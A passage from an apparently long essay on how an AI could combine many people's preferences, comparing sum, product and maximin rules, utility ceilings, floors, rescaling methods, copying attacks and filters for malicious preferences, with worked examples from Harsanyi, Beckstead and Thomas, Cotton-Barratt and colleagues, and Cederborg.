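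We could avoid the constant by applying maximin to gains over a baseline. Stastny and colleagues say that under this version, unlike under the product rule, improving the available options never makes anyone worse off. If we measure gains from the harmless outcome, the AI leaves the victim alone whatever level the spectators start at. But the choice of baseline causes the same trouble as in the product rule, and when the baseline is 0, the agent that gains least still gets nearly everything. A rule based only on gains also gives no priority to someone who starts in agony.

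Another approach is to ask people to compare whole lives, such as whether it would be better to be Ann, with her circumstances, abilities and aims, or Bob with his. Rawls considers a version of this idea, taken from Arrow, in which everybody ranks all such combinations in the same way. The shared ranking would supply the levels that maximin requires.

Rawls doubts that such a ranking exists. He imagines a society where one group values gentleness and the contemplation of nature, and the other enjoys risk and competition. Each finds the other's way of life distasteful and judges lives by its own standards. To share a ranking, they would have to become what he calls "bare persons", who would drop any attachment or loyalty for a life that ranked higher. He also quotes Arrow's own worry that reducing people to a list of qualities denies their individuality.

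An AI could limit itself to comparisons that nearly everyone's extrapolated preferences support. These would probably include the judgment that a victim at the maximum level of harm is worse off than a comfortable spectator. They are less likely to settle how badly off a comfortable fanatic is after their cause has lost, because the nine others may think the fanatic is merely disappointed, while the fanatic may think no fate could be worse.

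## Bounding and rescaling utilities

Each of the three rules can favour an unusual agent far too much, often because of the size of the numbers in that agent's utility function. An obvious remedy is to bound or rescale the utilities before combining them. Bounding sets a maximum or minimum for an agent's utility and ignores anything beyond it. Rescaling, or normalisation, multiplies each agent's utility function by a constant, chosen so that all the functions have the same size by some measure.

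Unlike rescaling, bounding an agent's utilities can change which gambles they favor. Suppose victory for Fred's cause is worth 1,000 to him, a comfortable life is worth 1, and having neither is worth 0. If we divide all of these numbers by 1,000, Fred will still give up comfort for any chance of victory better than one in a thousand. If we instead cap his utility at 100, the numbers describe someone who would give up comfort only for a chance better than one in a hundred. An AI using the capped numbers would turn down a one-in-500 chance that Fred wants, even if nobody else cared either way. This violates Strong Pareto, the condition in Harsanyi's theorem that protects a preference nobody opposes. Rescaling never does this under the sum rule, because it only changes the weights in the sum.

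### Ceilings

In the first example, suppose the AI counts the fanatic's victory as worth at most B, while each of the nine others still has 1 at stake. Under the sum rule, the fanatic can then win only if B is more than 9. A ceiling of 8 therefore stops the fanatic, however large M is, while a ceiling of 10 doesn't change the outcome. In a world of eight billion people, a ceiling of a million would easily stop a lone fanatic, but about 8,000 fanatics with the same cause and stakes at the ceiling could still take the whole future. Setting a ceiling also requires a common unit, so we still have to compare people's utilities.

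A ceiling has a much larger effect when the AI can partly satisfy the fanatic. Suppose p is a share of resources, M is a million and the ceiling is 100. The fanatic reaches the ceiling with a ten-thousandth of the resources, and giving them more adds nothing to the total. The sum rule now gives the fanatic a ten-thousandth instead of everything, even though the ceiling is well above 9.

Under maximin, a ceiling on utility can make matters worse. If p is a probability and a fanatic's M is a million, a ceiling of 1 raises the fanatic's chance of victory from one in a million to one half. Under the product rule, the chance remains one in ten, because a ceiling on the utility of a victory that either happens or doesn't only reduces M, which doesn't affect that rule's result.

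Bounding helps most clearly with unbounded agents. The sum rule had no best option on the collector's endless list of projects, because the expected yield kept rising. With any ceiling, the expected yield eventually falls, so there is a best option. If the ceiling is below 576 stars, no project is worth more than the 9 units the other people would lose. With a ceiling of 1,000, the AI picks the sixth project and sacrifices all nine people for a one-in-64 chance of success.

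### The devil's deals

If people would put ceilings on their own utilities after enough reflection, an AI that used those ceilings wouldn't overrule anybody. But it is hard to say whether a reasonable person would have a ceiling. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) begins with a story about someone on their deathbed. God gives them a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by only a tenth of a percent, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and they die that night.

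Beckstead and Thomas show that however we rank risky prospects, we must be timid, be reckless or give up transitivity. If we are timid, we sometimes refuse a tiny extra risk no matter how much it would increase the prize. If we are reckless, which is the same as being probability fanatics, we would give up any sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize. If we give up transitivity, we deny that A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. Someone who maximizes expected utility is timid if their utility has an upper bound and reckless otherwise.

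A ceiling on utility has some odd consequences. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would bring a person very close to their ceiling. They face a coin toss that gives them those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. They can raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years by accepting one extra second of misery on tails. They should refuse, because the extra years would add almost no utility.

A ceiling on utility doesn't rule out favoring very unlikely benefits either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was good too. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the past was good. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the past was terrible. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling and the first policy adds almost nothing. The second policy can therefore rank higher, although it will almost certainly help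 nobody.

A more direct argument for probability fanaticism starts by supposing that we would rather save one life for certain than take a tiny chance of creating happy lives, however many. We are also unsure how much happiness there has been in places we can't affect, such as ancient India. If our uncertainty about India is spread widely enough, the long shot can give the world a better chance of reaching any given level of total happiness. It would then be strange not to prefer it. But we know that if we learned the truth about ancient India, whatever it was, we would go back to preferring the sure thing. It seems irrational to hold a preference that we know any discovery would reverse.

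Someone who accepts a ceiling on total happiness can reply that the discovery would matter, because if ancient India was miserable, the world is further from the ceiling and a large prize is worth more. This avoids the reversal, but it makes whom we should help today depend on ancient history. Beckstead and Thomas find that hard to accept, since improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people could hardly become trivial because things once went well in a remote galaxy.

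Having no ceiling also causes problems. The collector would prefer the gamble with an infinite expected number of stars to any number the gamble could yield, so whatever it won, it would swap its winnings for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless view either leads to something like this or violates the even more basic principle that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well no matter what happens. They also show that, under weak assumptions, reckless agents would give up any finite good for the slightest chance of an infinite one.

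We could leave everyone's utility unchanged and tell the AI to ignore very small probabilities. Suppose it ignores any chance below one in a million. The collector's nineteenth project has about one chance in 524,000 of succeeding and the twentieth falls just below the threshold, so the sum rule selects the nineteenth. The nine others still lose everything for a project that will almost certainly fail. Beckstead and Thomas also see no way to set a threshold that excludes every objectionable long shot without excluding others.

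A ceiling on utility seems most natural for things people want for themselves, since many of us might be close to satisfied after a million good years. It is less natural for saving other people's lives, where the last life saved seems to matter as much as the first. An AI that put a ceiling on every wish would probably represent some people's selfish wishes fairly well but misrepresent their concern for others.

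### Floors

Floors on utilities are dangerous for victims, though they may seem fair if ceilings are reasonable. A floor would also stop someone from controlling the AI by regarding an outcome as infinitely bad, which was a serious problem under maximin.

Suppose there are 400,000 spectators instead of a million. Maximum harm would give them a total of 400 units and take 500 from the victim, so the sum rule protects the victim. But if nobody's loss can count for more than 100, maximum harm produces a gain of 400 against a loss of 100, and the sum rule selects it. The cap reduces the number of spectators needed to outweigh the victim from half a million to 100,000.

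The victim's utility reaches the floor when the amount of harm, t, is 0.2, and the AI counts no loss from any further harm. The AI would even prefer a 99 percent chance of maximum harm, with a 1 percent chance of none, to a certain t of 0.2, because it counts the expected loss as 99 for the gamble and 100 for the certain harm. For the victim, the expected losses are 495 and 100. A gradual limit has the same problem. If the AI counts the victim's loss as 100 × (1 − e⁻⁵ᵗ), its figure is close to the victim's for very small harms, but it still counts maximum harm as a loss of only about 99.

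Beckstead and Thomas are especially skeptical of floors, since further years of a bad life seem no less bad than earlier ones. Floors also lead to extreme risk-seeking about terrible outcomes, they add, as in the AI's preference for the 99 percent chance. We might therefore want ceilings without floors, but because only differences in utility matter to the sum rule, someone could then gain influence by having enormous losses to avoid instead of enormous gains to make. The ceiling would not limit a fanatic who assigns −1,000,000 to defeat and 0 to victory.

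### Equal ranges

The simplest rescaling, used by Karni and Weymark, gives each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. The table compares the results with and without rescaling for a fanatic with an M of a million and a crowd of a million spectators. The product rule uses a baseline of 0 on the original scale.

| Rule | Fanatic's share (p), original | Fanatic's share, rescaled | Harm (t), original | Harm, rescaled |
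|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Maximin | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

After rescaling, the fanatic has the same weight as each of the nine people who disagree with it, so the sum rule gives it nothing. The product rule's choice doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on the units of anyone's utility. Under maximin the fanatic gains a lot, because it now needs half the future to be as well off as everyone else.

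The victim fares worse. Suffering no harm is the victim's best outcome and each spectator's worst, so the victim's rescaled utility is 1 − t and each spectator's is t. A spectator's gain of a thousandth of a unit now counts as much as the victim's loss of 500. Under the sum rule, any two spectators can outweigh the victim, whereas before rescaling it took more than half a million. Under maximin, the AI raises t to 0.5, which leaves the victim with a utility of −249 on the original scale.

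When there are only two possible outcomes, adding rescaled utilities is the same as taking a majority vote, which brings back the problem of the bare majority. If 51 people would mildly like to see the other 49 suffer, the original sum rule protects the 49, but the rescaled one doesn't.

In these two examples, maximin applied to equal ranges gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from bargaining theory if the baseline is each person's worst outcome. This solution gives everyone the same fraction of their largest possible gain. It drops Nash's condition about irrelevant alternatives and, for two people, replaces it with the condition that extra options can't leave Ann worse off if they let her have more at every level of Bob's utility.

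The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution disadvantages people who are easily satisfied. In the example where nine people each wanted only a twentieth of the resources and a tenth person always wanted more, the product rule fully satisfied the nine. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the tenth person 69 percent of the resources and the nine only 69 percent of what they wanted. The nine lose almost a third of their utility because the tenth person could in principle use everything.

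### Which options to include

The spectators' malice looked as strong as the victim's agony because harm to the victim was the only thing at stake. Real spectators would care far more about other things, so their malice would look weaker if the list of outcomes included those things.

Suppose there are 400,000 spectators, and we add a catastrophe that would leave everybody at −499. Nobody wants it and no rule would select it, but it stretches each spectator's range to about 500. Maximum harm to the victim now raises each spectator's rescaled utility by about 0.000002, or 0.8 in total. The victim would lose 1, so the sum rule selects no harm. Maximin selects a t of about 0.000002, which lowers the victim's utility by a thousandth of a unit on the original scale. With a million spectators, the sum rule still selects maximum harm, as it did before rescaling.

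So an outcome that will never happen can determine whether the AI hurts someone. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on rescaling methods, notes that every method has this kind of dependence unless it makes one party a dictator or sometimes selects an option when another would be better for everyone.

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call a method "narrow" if it rescales utilities afresh for each decision and "broad" if it rescales them once, over all the decisions that might arise. They focus on moral theories and treat people as a parallel case. They prefer broad methods, partly because some decisions matter more to one party than to another. For example, whether to lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, and a narrow method can't reflect this difference.

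They also prove that narrow methods can produce cyclic preferences. In an equivalent case with people, four out of ten rank C above B above A, three rank A above C above B, and three rank B above A above C. When only two options are available, rescaling reduces the decision to a majority vote, so B beats A by seven to three, C beats B by seven to three, and A beats C by six to four. The AI would pay to exchange A for B, B for C, and C for A.

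To use the broad version, we would need to know roughly where an outcome lies among everything that could happen. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this drawback because they are describing the correct answer rather than a practical procedure, but somebody building an AI would need both.

### Rewards for exaggeration

Equal ranges favor people who see things in black and white. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe Sophie, who is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1 percent confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. If both theories have the same range, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie should then tell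 the truth, even if her confidence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001 percent.

The same would be true of people. Someone who regards every outcome as either perfect or intolerable has their whole utility range at stake in many decisions, while someone who can imagine a few wonderful and a few dreadful outcomes but finds the rest middling rarely has much at stake.

This gives people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose Ann's utilities for three options are 1, 0.6 and 0, and each point she reports raises an option's chance of winning by the same small amount, at the expense of the others. Her average utility is about 0.53, so she does best by reporting 1 for the two options above it and 0 for the one below. If everyone did this, the result would be approval voting, in which people mark each option as acceptable or not.

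An AI that could work out people's preferences for itself wouldn't be fooled by false reports. But people could still try to change what they want, for example by cultivating outrage until every compromise seemed intolerable. When everyone's utilities are scaled to the same range, this is the closest anyone can come to making themselves a utility monster.

### Equal variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose setting everyone's variance equal instead. Variance is the average squared distance between a person's utilities and their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Both measure the spread of utilities across all the options, not just the gap between the best and worst.

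Suppose there are 100 options. Ann considers fifty of them perfect, with a utility of 1, and fifty intolerable, with a utility of 0. Her standard deviation is 0.5. Bob has one favorite at 1, one option he dreads at 0, and 98 others at 0.5, so his standard deviation is about 0.07. Rescaling both standard deviations to 1 makes the gap between best and worst options 2 for Ann and about 14 for Bob. Bob then has more influence than Ann in the few choices that involve his favorite or the option he dreads, and none when the AI is choosing among the 98 options he considers equal.

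Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two arguments that equalizing the variance of each person's utilities gives everyone an equal say. The first starts from someone who is indifferent between all the options and so has no influence. We can measure anyone else's influence by how far their utilities are from being all the same. If we treat the utilities as coordinates in space and use ordinary straight-line distance, equal influence means equal variance. (A different measure of distance gives equal ranges.) The second argument is based on voting power. If we add a tiny amount of weight to someone's preferences, without knowing how the rest of the decision will go, they should expect to benefit as much as anyone else would. That also leads to equal variance. They present their conclusion as tentative, since other ways of making "equal say" precise favor other methods.

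Equal variance also removes the incentive for Ann's kind of exaggeration. If each point she reports raises an option's chance of winning by the same amount, and her variance must stay fixed, her best report is proportional to her true utilities. Rating every option at an extreme would use up variance on distinctions she doesn't care about.

But this depends on Ann not knowing which options are likely to win. If she finds out that the real contest is between two of the 100 options, she can pretend to be indifferent between the other 98. The gap between those two then rises from 2 to 14, giving her seven times as much influence on the result. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that, with the same two exceptions as before, no method of rescaling is immune to lying.

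In the fanatic and spectator examples, rescaling utilities to equal variance gives the same results as rescaling them to equal ranges if we weight all values of p or t equally. This is because everyone's utility changes at a constant rate as p or t rises, so the utilities all have the same shape, except that some rise while others fall. The sum rule still selects maximum harm to the victim.

### The man with one wish

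Cederborg found a more serious problem with equal variance. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a man, also called Bob, who gives the maximum utility to exactly one option and the minimum to every other. The AI's most important decision will be what kind of AI should succeed it, and Bob's top option is one exact design for that successor, created as soon as possible.

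Cederborg argues that Bob would outvote billions of people, and we can calculate how many options this would take. Suppose there are K options, and an ordinary person finds about half of them close to the best and half close to the worst. That person's utilities have a standard deviation of 1/2, so the gap between best and worst is 2 after rescaling. Bob assigns a utility of 1 to one option and 0 to the rest. His utilities have a mean of 1/K and a variance of (1/K) × (1 − 1/K), so their standard deviation is about 1/√K when K is large, and his gap after rescaling is about √K.

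If N ordinary people all consider Bob's design close to the worst option and agree on another that is close to the best, together they have 2N at stake. Bob wins once √K exceeds 2N, so the number of options, K, must exceed 4N². For eight billion people, that is about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options.

This is a large number, but an AI choosing its successor would have far more options. One family of designs in Cederborg's post gives each person a delegate with anywhere from 0 to 10²⁰ votes. Even with two people, there would be about 10⁴⁰ such designs. Ordinary people would rate a great many of them close to their best option and a great many close to their worst, because small changes to a good or bad world rarely matter much to them.

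Cederborg adds that Bob wins under two related methods discussed by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. By the same calculation as before, he wins much sooner under these methods than under equal variance.

| What rescaling makes equal | Number of ordinary people Bob counts for | Options Bob needs to outvote eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | he never can |
| Variance | √K/2 | 2.6 × 10²⁰ |
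| Average difference between two random options | K/4 | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Average distance from the median option | K/2 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Best option minus average option | 1/2 | he never can |

The last method, one of those defined in *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, seems to deal with Bob very well but is vulnerable to his mirror image. Suppose only one option in a trillion is a future that nearly everyone would love. A spoilant who hates exactly those futures, and is equally content with all the others, has an average utility almost as high as their best. After rescaling, the gap between the futures they hate and the others is about a trillion, compared with about 1 for each person who wants such a future. That one spoilant can therefore block all of these futures even if eight billion people want them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject the method for the related reason that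 it treats a theory and its exact opposite unequally.

Cederborg points out that none of this should worry a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, because that person chooses between only a few actions. With 20 options, a theory concerned with only one of them would carry a little more weight than two ordinary theories. Bob gains control because a powerful AI has so many more options.

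The AI doesn't have to count every design as a separate option with equal weight, but changing the weights may not help. Variance isn't defined until we assign weights, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest using the probability that a decision-maker would give each option before learning anything about the world. Bob's exact design would be extraordinarily improbable under that weighting. If its weight is q, his gap is about 1/√q, so the less likely his wish is, the more influence he has.

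Grouping similar designs works better. Suppose the AI divides all possible successors into 1,000 types with equal weight and picks a design at random from whichever type wins. Bob cares only about the type that contains his design, so his gap is about 32 and he counts as much as about 16 ordinary people. That is still too much influence, but he no longer controls the future. The drawback is that whoever draws up the types decides which differences matter. If two religions differ on a point that outsiders consider trivial, a coarse list might put worlds run by either one in the same type.

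Another difficulty is that adding outcomes to the list helped the victim, by showing how little the spectators really cared, but a longer and more detailed list gives Bob more power under equal variance. Equal ranges avoid this because Bob counts as one person on any list, but they give too much influence to people who rate every outcome at one extreme or the other. The product rule, with each person's worst outcome as the baseline, gives Bob's design only one chance in N + 1.

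### Copies

Rescaling is meant to give everyone an equal say, which creates a reason to become more than one person.

Imagine a villain who can scan his brain and run it on a computer. Shortly before an AI is due to combine humanity's extrapolated preferences, he makes a trillion copies of himself. He doesn't have room to store a trillion separate brain scans, but the copies are nearly identical, so he compresses them into an archive not much larger than a single scan. He gives each copy a slightly different experience so that the AI will count them as different people. Everyone else on Earth now makes up less than 1 percent of the population.

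Neither a ceiling nor rescaling protects against copies, because each copy has ordinary utilities. If the copies share a goal, the rescaled sum rule gives them everything and the product rule gives them about 99 percent. Maximin isn't affected by the number of copies, because the lowest utility is the same whether one person has it or a trillion do. But under maximin with equal ranges, a single dissenter could get half the future even without copies.

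The villain's plan works only if the copies want the same outcome. If each copy wants to rule the world personally, the trillion copies will compete with him and with each other. He would do better with an impersonal goal, such as the victory of his cause or the end of the human race, which is the kind of goal that fanatics and spoilants have.

To stop people from gaining influence by making copies of themselves, we could count nearly identical people as one person. But it is hard to do this without also reducing the influence of ordinary people who think alike, and a party with ten members could end up with almost as much say as one with ten million. We could instead count only people who were alive before copying became possible, although it is not obvious why groups should keep the influence they gained by growing before that date but gain none by growing later. We could also weight people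 by how much thinking or experience they have had, which would give a trillion barely running copies almost no influence. Gaining influence through copies would then take more computing power instead of more storage, which would favor whoever could afford the most computers.

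## Removing anti-social preferences before aggregation

Ceilings and common scales did little for the victim in the second example, because they change a preference's weight but not its content. A more direct remedy is laundering, or removing or altering some preferences, such as malicious ones, before combining preferences. If the calculation leaves out the spectators' wish to see the victim harmed, the number of spectators doesn't matter.

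### Reasons to leave preferences out

Harsanyi's theorem supports the sum rule, but his *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977) excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum, even when they are a person's true preferences. Harsanyi thinks we owe it to people to help satisfy their preferences because of a general goodwill toward them, and goodwill toward Fred can't oblige anyone to help him hurt Steve out of malice. Fred remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality is excluded.

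Malicious preferences need a separate exclusion because correcting people's mistakes may not remove them. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, replaces actual preferences with informed ones, so a man with pneumonia who asks for the wrong drug counts as preferring the one that would cure him. He also drops "spurious" preferences, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands all day or a taste that someone fakes because it is fashionable. Extrapolation in CEV would make many of the same corrections, but a sadist might be well informed, free of compulsions and honest with himself.

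Harsanyi has no clear test for what to exclude. In a footnote, he says that the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who also wanted to disregard illegitimate interests, never gave a formal criterion for them. Harsanyi thinks a satisfactory theory would be a major step forward but leaves it for another occasion. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects to a related exclusion of decisions made rashly or in strong excitement, arguing that it makes Harsanyi's theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to liberty.

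Harsanyi's rule utilitarianism would protect the victim without excluding any preferences only if fear of being harmed lowered people's utility enough. Harsanyi judged a moral rule by the effects it would have if everyone knew about it. For example, if people knew that anyone could break a promise whenever this slightly raised total utility, they would stop relying on promises. In the same way, people would be afraid if they knew that a large enough crowd could have anyone hurt. Suppose the AI picks the victim at random from the 1,000,001 people in the example. Each person then has an expected loss of about 0.0005 and an expected gain of about 0.001. A rule allowing the harm would still raise total utility unless fear lowered each person's utility by another 0.0005.

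The term "laundering" comes from Robert Goodin's 1986 essay "Laundering Preferences". Goodin distinguishes filtering the preferences that go into a collective decision from filtering its outcomes, for example through rights that forbid certain results. He defends filtering the inputs, partly because people already do it themselves. Someone who has to argue for a policy in public will usually leave out their spite and appeal to reasons that others could accept. This depends on the audience, since a crowd that shares someone's hatred won't make them ashamed of it. An AI that worked out people's preferences directly would also skip the public argument, unless it extrapolated how that argument would go.

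Ronald Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) questions whether to count external preferences, which are a much wider class. A personal preference is about what I get, and an external preference is about what other people get. Suppose a city can build either a swimming pool or a theater, and many people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If we count these external preferences, each swimmer benefits from other people's preferences as well as their own, which Dworkin considers a form of double counting.

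Double counting can hurt people even when nobody is malicious. Suppose Bob would lose 500 units of utility by giving a kidney to a famous singer, who would gain 400. Under the sum rule, Bob keeps his kidney. But if a million fans each gain 0.001 from the singer's recovery, the transplant raises the total by 900, and the AI takes the kidney.

The economist Ng also rejects both kinds of external preference. Replying to Harsanyi, he argues that social evaluation should ignore concern for other people's welfare, whether altruistic or malicious, when it makes someone's preferences diverge from their own welfare. This treats everyone evenly, but an AI that ignored all such concern would misunderstand what many people care about most. Harsanyi points out that parents who make sacrifices for their children do so mainly to make the children happy, not for their own pleasure.

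Dworkin himself doubted that we could separate the two kinds of preference, which he thought were sometimes "inextricably tied together" (Riley 2008, *The Interpretation of Maximizing Utilitarianism*). For example, a prejudiced person may have a very strong preference about whom to live near, which concerns their own life but depends entirely on contempt for others. Harsanyi accepted that the two might be inseparable, but replied that utilitarians could still refuse to count some choices because of their content.

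Riley doubts that utilitarians can consistently exclude anti-social preferences. If satisfactions differ only in amount, there seems to be no utilitarian reason to count some and not others. He prefers a theory based on John Stuart Mill's, in which the kind of utility connected with justice outranks every other kind, whatever the amounts. Equal rights then come first, so the spectators' pleasure could not outweigh the victim's rights, however many spectators there were. This would be one of Goodin's filters on the output of aggregation.

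### Removing negative weights

Suppose each person's utility is the sum of a personal part, which covers what they want for themselves, and every other person's personal part multiplied by a weight. A positive weight represents concern for that person, and a negative weight represents ill will. The weight filter removes malice by changing every negative weight to zero. Changing the unit or zero point of someone's utility never makes a positive weight negative, so unlike a ceiling, this filter doesn't require us to compare people's utilities.

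In the spectator example, we can write each spectator's utility, 1 + 0.001t, as 1.000002 − 0.000002 × (1 − 500t). The first term is the personal part, and the second puts a weight of −0.000002 on the victim's utility, 1 − 500t. Filtering removes the second term, so each spectator's utility is 1.000002 whatever happens to the victim.

The sum rule then selects no harm, because harm only lowers the total. The product rule also selects no harm, even if its baseline is the random lottery, but it has to leave out people with nothing at stake because their gain of zero would make every product zero. Maximin selected harm to the victim when the spectators started at 0.2, but it now ranks every t up to about 0.0016 as equally good, and leximin breaks the tie in favor of no harm.

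If we remove anti-social preferences and also rescale everyone's utilities to the same range, the order matters. Suppose a sadist has 1 unit of utility at stake in his own life and 100 in other people's suffering. If we remove his sadistic preferences before rescaling, his ordinary wishes count as much as anyone else's. If we rescale first, he is left with less than a hundredth of an ordinary person's influence. Harsanyi's idea that a sadist stays in the moral community without his malice seems to favor removing the preferences first.

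Finding the weights in the first place is harder. In the fanatic example, the fanatic's utility, pM, equals M − M(1 − p), where 1 − p is the utility of each other person. The same numbers are therefore consistent with a fanatic that cares only about its cause and with one that cares only about making one of the nine others worse off. Similarly, the spectators might enjoy the noise and have no interest in the victim's pain.

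The AI has to consider other outcomes to tell these motives apart. Suppose a painkiller would spare the victim pain without changing anything the spectators see or hear. Spectators who object to the painkiller want the victim to suffer, and the filter removes that preference. Spectators who don't object only want to watch the show, so their preference still counts. If no painkiller exists, the sum rule still selects maximum harm for their benefit, because the filter doesn't remove preferences that are merely indifferent to the victim's suffering.

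### Asking the person concerned

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg proposes counting a preference about any person only if it is a form of concern for that person's well-being or if that person would approve of the AI taking it into account. This rule doesn't depend on finding a hostile motive.

The spectators' preferences about t are about the victim, who wouldn't approve of counting them, and they aren't a form of concern. The AI therefore ignores them, and all three rules give the same results as with the weight filter. It seems the AI would also ignore the preferences of spectators who only like the show, because the show is still something done to the victim. In the moral parliament, the sadists' delegates could no longer threaten the heretics with the maximum punishment, so the heretics would have no reason to accept a lesser one.

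Cederborg thinks the underlying problem is that if an AI does what billions of people want, Steve has almost no influence over which preferences about Steve it adopts. Cederborg considers this influence necessary for any safe version, and concludes that an AI that gave it to Steve would no longer be doing what the group wants.

The rule depends heavily on what makes a preference "about" Steve. If Steve plays the drums at night, Ann's wish for quiet concerns both her sleep and his drumming, and it should count without his approval. But if we say her wish is only about herself, a spectator might say the same about wanting an entertaining evening. People can tell these cases apart by common sense, but an AI would need a definition.

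### Imagining that other people's lives are already as we like them

Another proposal combines people's preferences in two rounds of bargaining. The first round leaves out most of their preferences about each other, and the second adds them back.

Suppose a person's utility is u(x, z, y), where x is their own experiences, z is everyone else's experiences, and y is anything else they care about that nobody experiences directly. For the first round, we replace u with

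u*(x, z, y) = the largest value of u(x, z′, y) over every possible z′.

We evaluate a person's own life as if everyone else's experiences were exactly as that person would like. The evaluation assumes that a sadist's enemies are suffering and that a parent's children are happy, so neither the sadist nor the parent has any reason to bargain over what the others actually experience.

The first round uses these adjusted utilities, with everyone's death as the baseline. We then evaluate the resulting outcome using each person's original utility function. These values become the baseline for the second round, which uses the original preferences, including the malicious ones. Nobody can end up worse off than after the first round.

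In the spectator example, only the victim cares about t in the first round, so there is no harm. In the second round, any harm would leave the victim below the baseline, so t stays at 0. We got the same result by choosing everyone's unharmed life as the baseline, but here nobody had to decide what an unharmed life was.

It also works better than that baseline when there is something new to share. In an earlier example, nine heretics and a sadist shared twenty cakes, and the product rule gave the sadist eleven because he resented the others' cakes. If we start from what everyone had before the cakes arrived, the first round gives each person two. In the second round, nothing could please the sadist more without leaving some heretic worse off than with two cakes, so the division stands. (The weight filter and Cederborg's rule also give everyone two.)

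The second round allows trades. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a private habit that disgusts the other, and neither cares much about keeping their own. The first round leaves both habits alone, and in the second round each agrees to stop in exchange for the other stopping.

A sadist might get past the first round by wanting an experience of his own that contains someone else's. For example, he might want to experience Steve's suffering in every detail, which could require the AI to create a copy of Steve inside the sadist's mind. To prevent this, the AI would need an account of when one mind contains another, and we don't have one.

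### Dropping people who would ignore everyone else

Arbital describes a filter that Yudkowsky would use only if CEV gave a terrible result. The procedure works as follows:

1. The AI works out the CEV of everyone on Earth.
2. It works out the CEV of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and uses this only to accept or reject everyone's CEV.
3. If the contributors' CEV rejects the result, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it discards any decision process that, given unchecked power, would neither extrapolate other people's wishes nor care about their welfare.
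4. The contributors' CEV accepts or rejects the new result. If it rejects this one too, the AI shuts down safely.

At each check, the AI removes the contributors' strategic reasons for rejecting a result, such as hoping for something better from the next step. Contributors can then reject a result only because it is too horrible in itself.

Arbital defends the filter as poetic justice. If Alice would act without regard for anyone else, she can't complain when others exclude her with the same disregard. This answers Alice's complaint, but it doesn't show that the filter excludes the right people.

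As we defined them, the spectators care only about harming the victim. Each would choose maximum harm if they had the power, so the filter would drop all of them. Real spectators might care about nearly everyone and still enjoy seeing one unpopular person humiliated. They would probably pass the filter, and their malicious preferences would still be counted. The filter also drops a fanatic who would take the whole future out of indifference to the other nine people. The other three methods don't affect such a fanatic unless the fanatic's preferences are actually about the other nine.

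### Four hard cases

The table shows what happens to a preference in four difficult cases, on what seems the most natural reading of each method.

| Preference | Weight filter | Cederborg's rule | Two rounds | Arbital's fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To punish wrongdoers as a moral duty | Removed if it requires them to suffer | Removed unless they approve | Satisfied only if they lose nothing | May remain |
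| To create new minds and make them suffer | Removed if the weights cover new minds | May remain | May remain | Removed if the person cares about nobody |
| To help someone who doesn't want the help | May remain | Remains | Satisfied only if that person loses nothing | Remains |
| To harm someone who accepts it | Removed if it is ill will | Remains | Can be satisfied | May remain |

**Punishment.** The people who threaten Cederborg's heretics believe punishing them is right. They may be conscientious and even kind to everyone else, so Arbital's fallback could leave them in. The weight filter would remove their wish, because a punishment that the heretics enjoyed wouldn't satisfy it. But the filter would also remove an ordinary wish for a murderer to get what he deserves. A wish to imprison the murderer so that he can't kill again would survive, because it comes from concern for his possible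 victims.

Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* similarly distinguishes antisocial preferences, a willingness to make others worse off even when it also harms oneself, from altruistic punishment, which is punishing someone for violating social norms. The two can look identical from outside, because in both cases someone accepts harm to themselves in order to hurt another person.

One person can also have both motives. *Evil pleasure* imagines a superhero who inflicts only as much suffering on criminals as his work requires, but enjoys inflicting it. Under the weight filter, the AI could still support his work because other people benefit from it, but it would give no weight to his wish for the criminals to suffer. An AI that added up pleasures instead of preferences would have to answer the separate question of whether his pleasure makes the world better.

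In Cederborg's example of a lesser punishment, the AI creates and tortures vast numbers of minds that each heretic cares about. If the sadists want this because it hurts the heretics, his rule removes the wish. But if some sadists just like creating minds and hurting them, their wish may not be about any existing person. The rule may then leave it in place, because it protects only the people whose preferences the AI combines, and the new minds aren't among them.

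Bargaining in two rounds has the same weakness, since only existing people's experiences count as x or z, and the suffering of new minds belongs to y. We could let sadists imagine that y is also as they would like. But if we did this for everyone, nobody would have a reason to bargain over y. If we did it only for people with extreme views, we might silence someone who would accept great sacrifices to prevent suffering.

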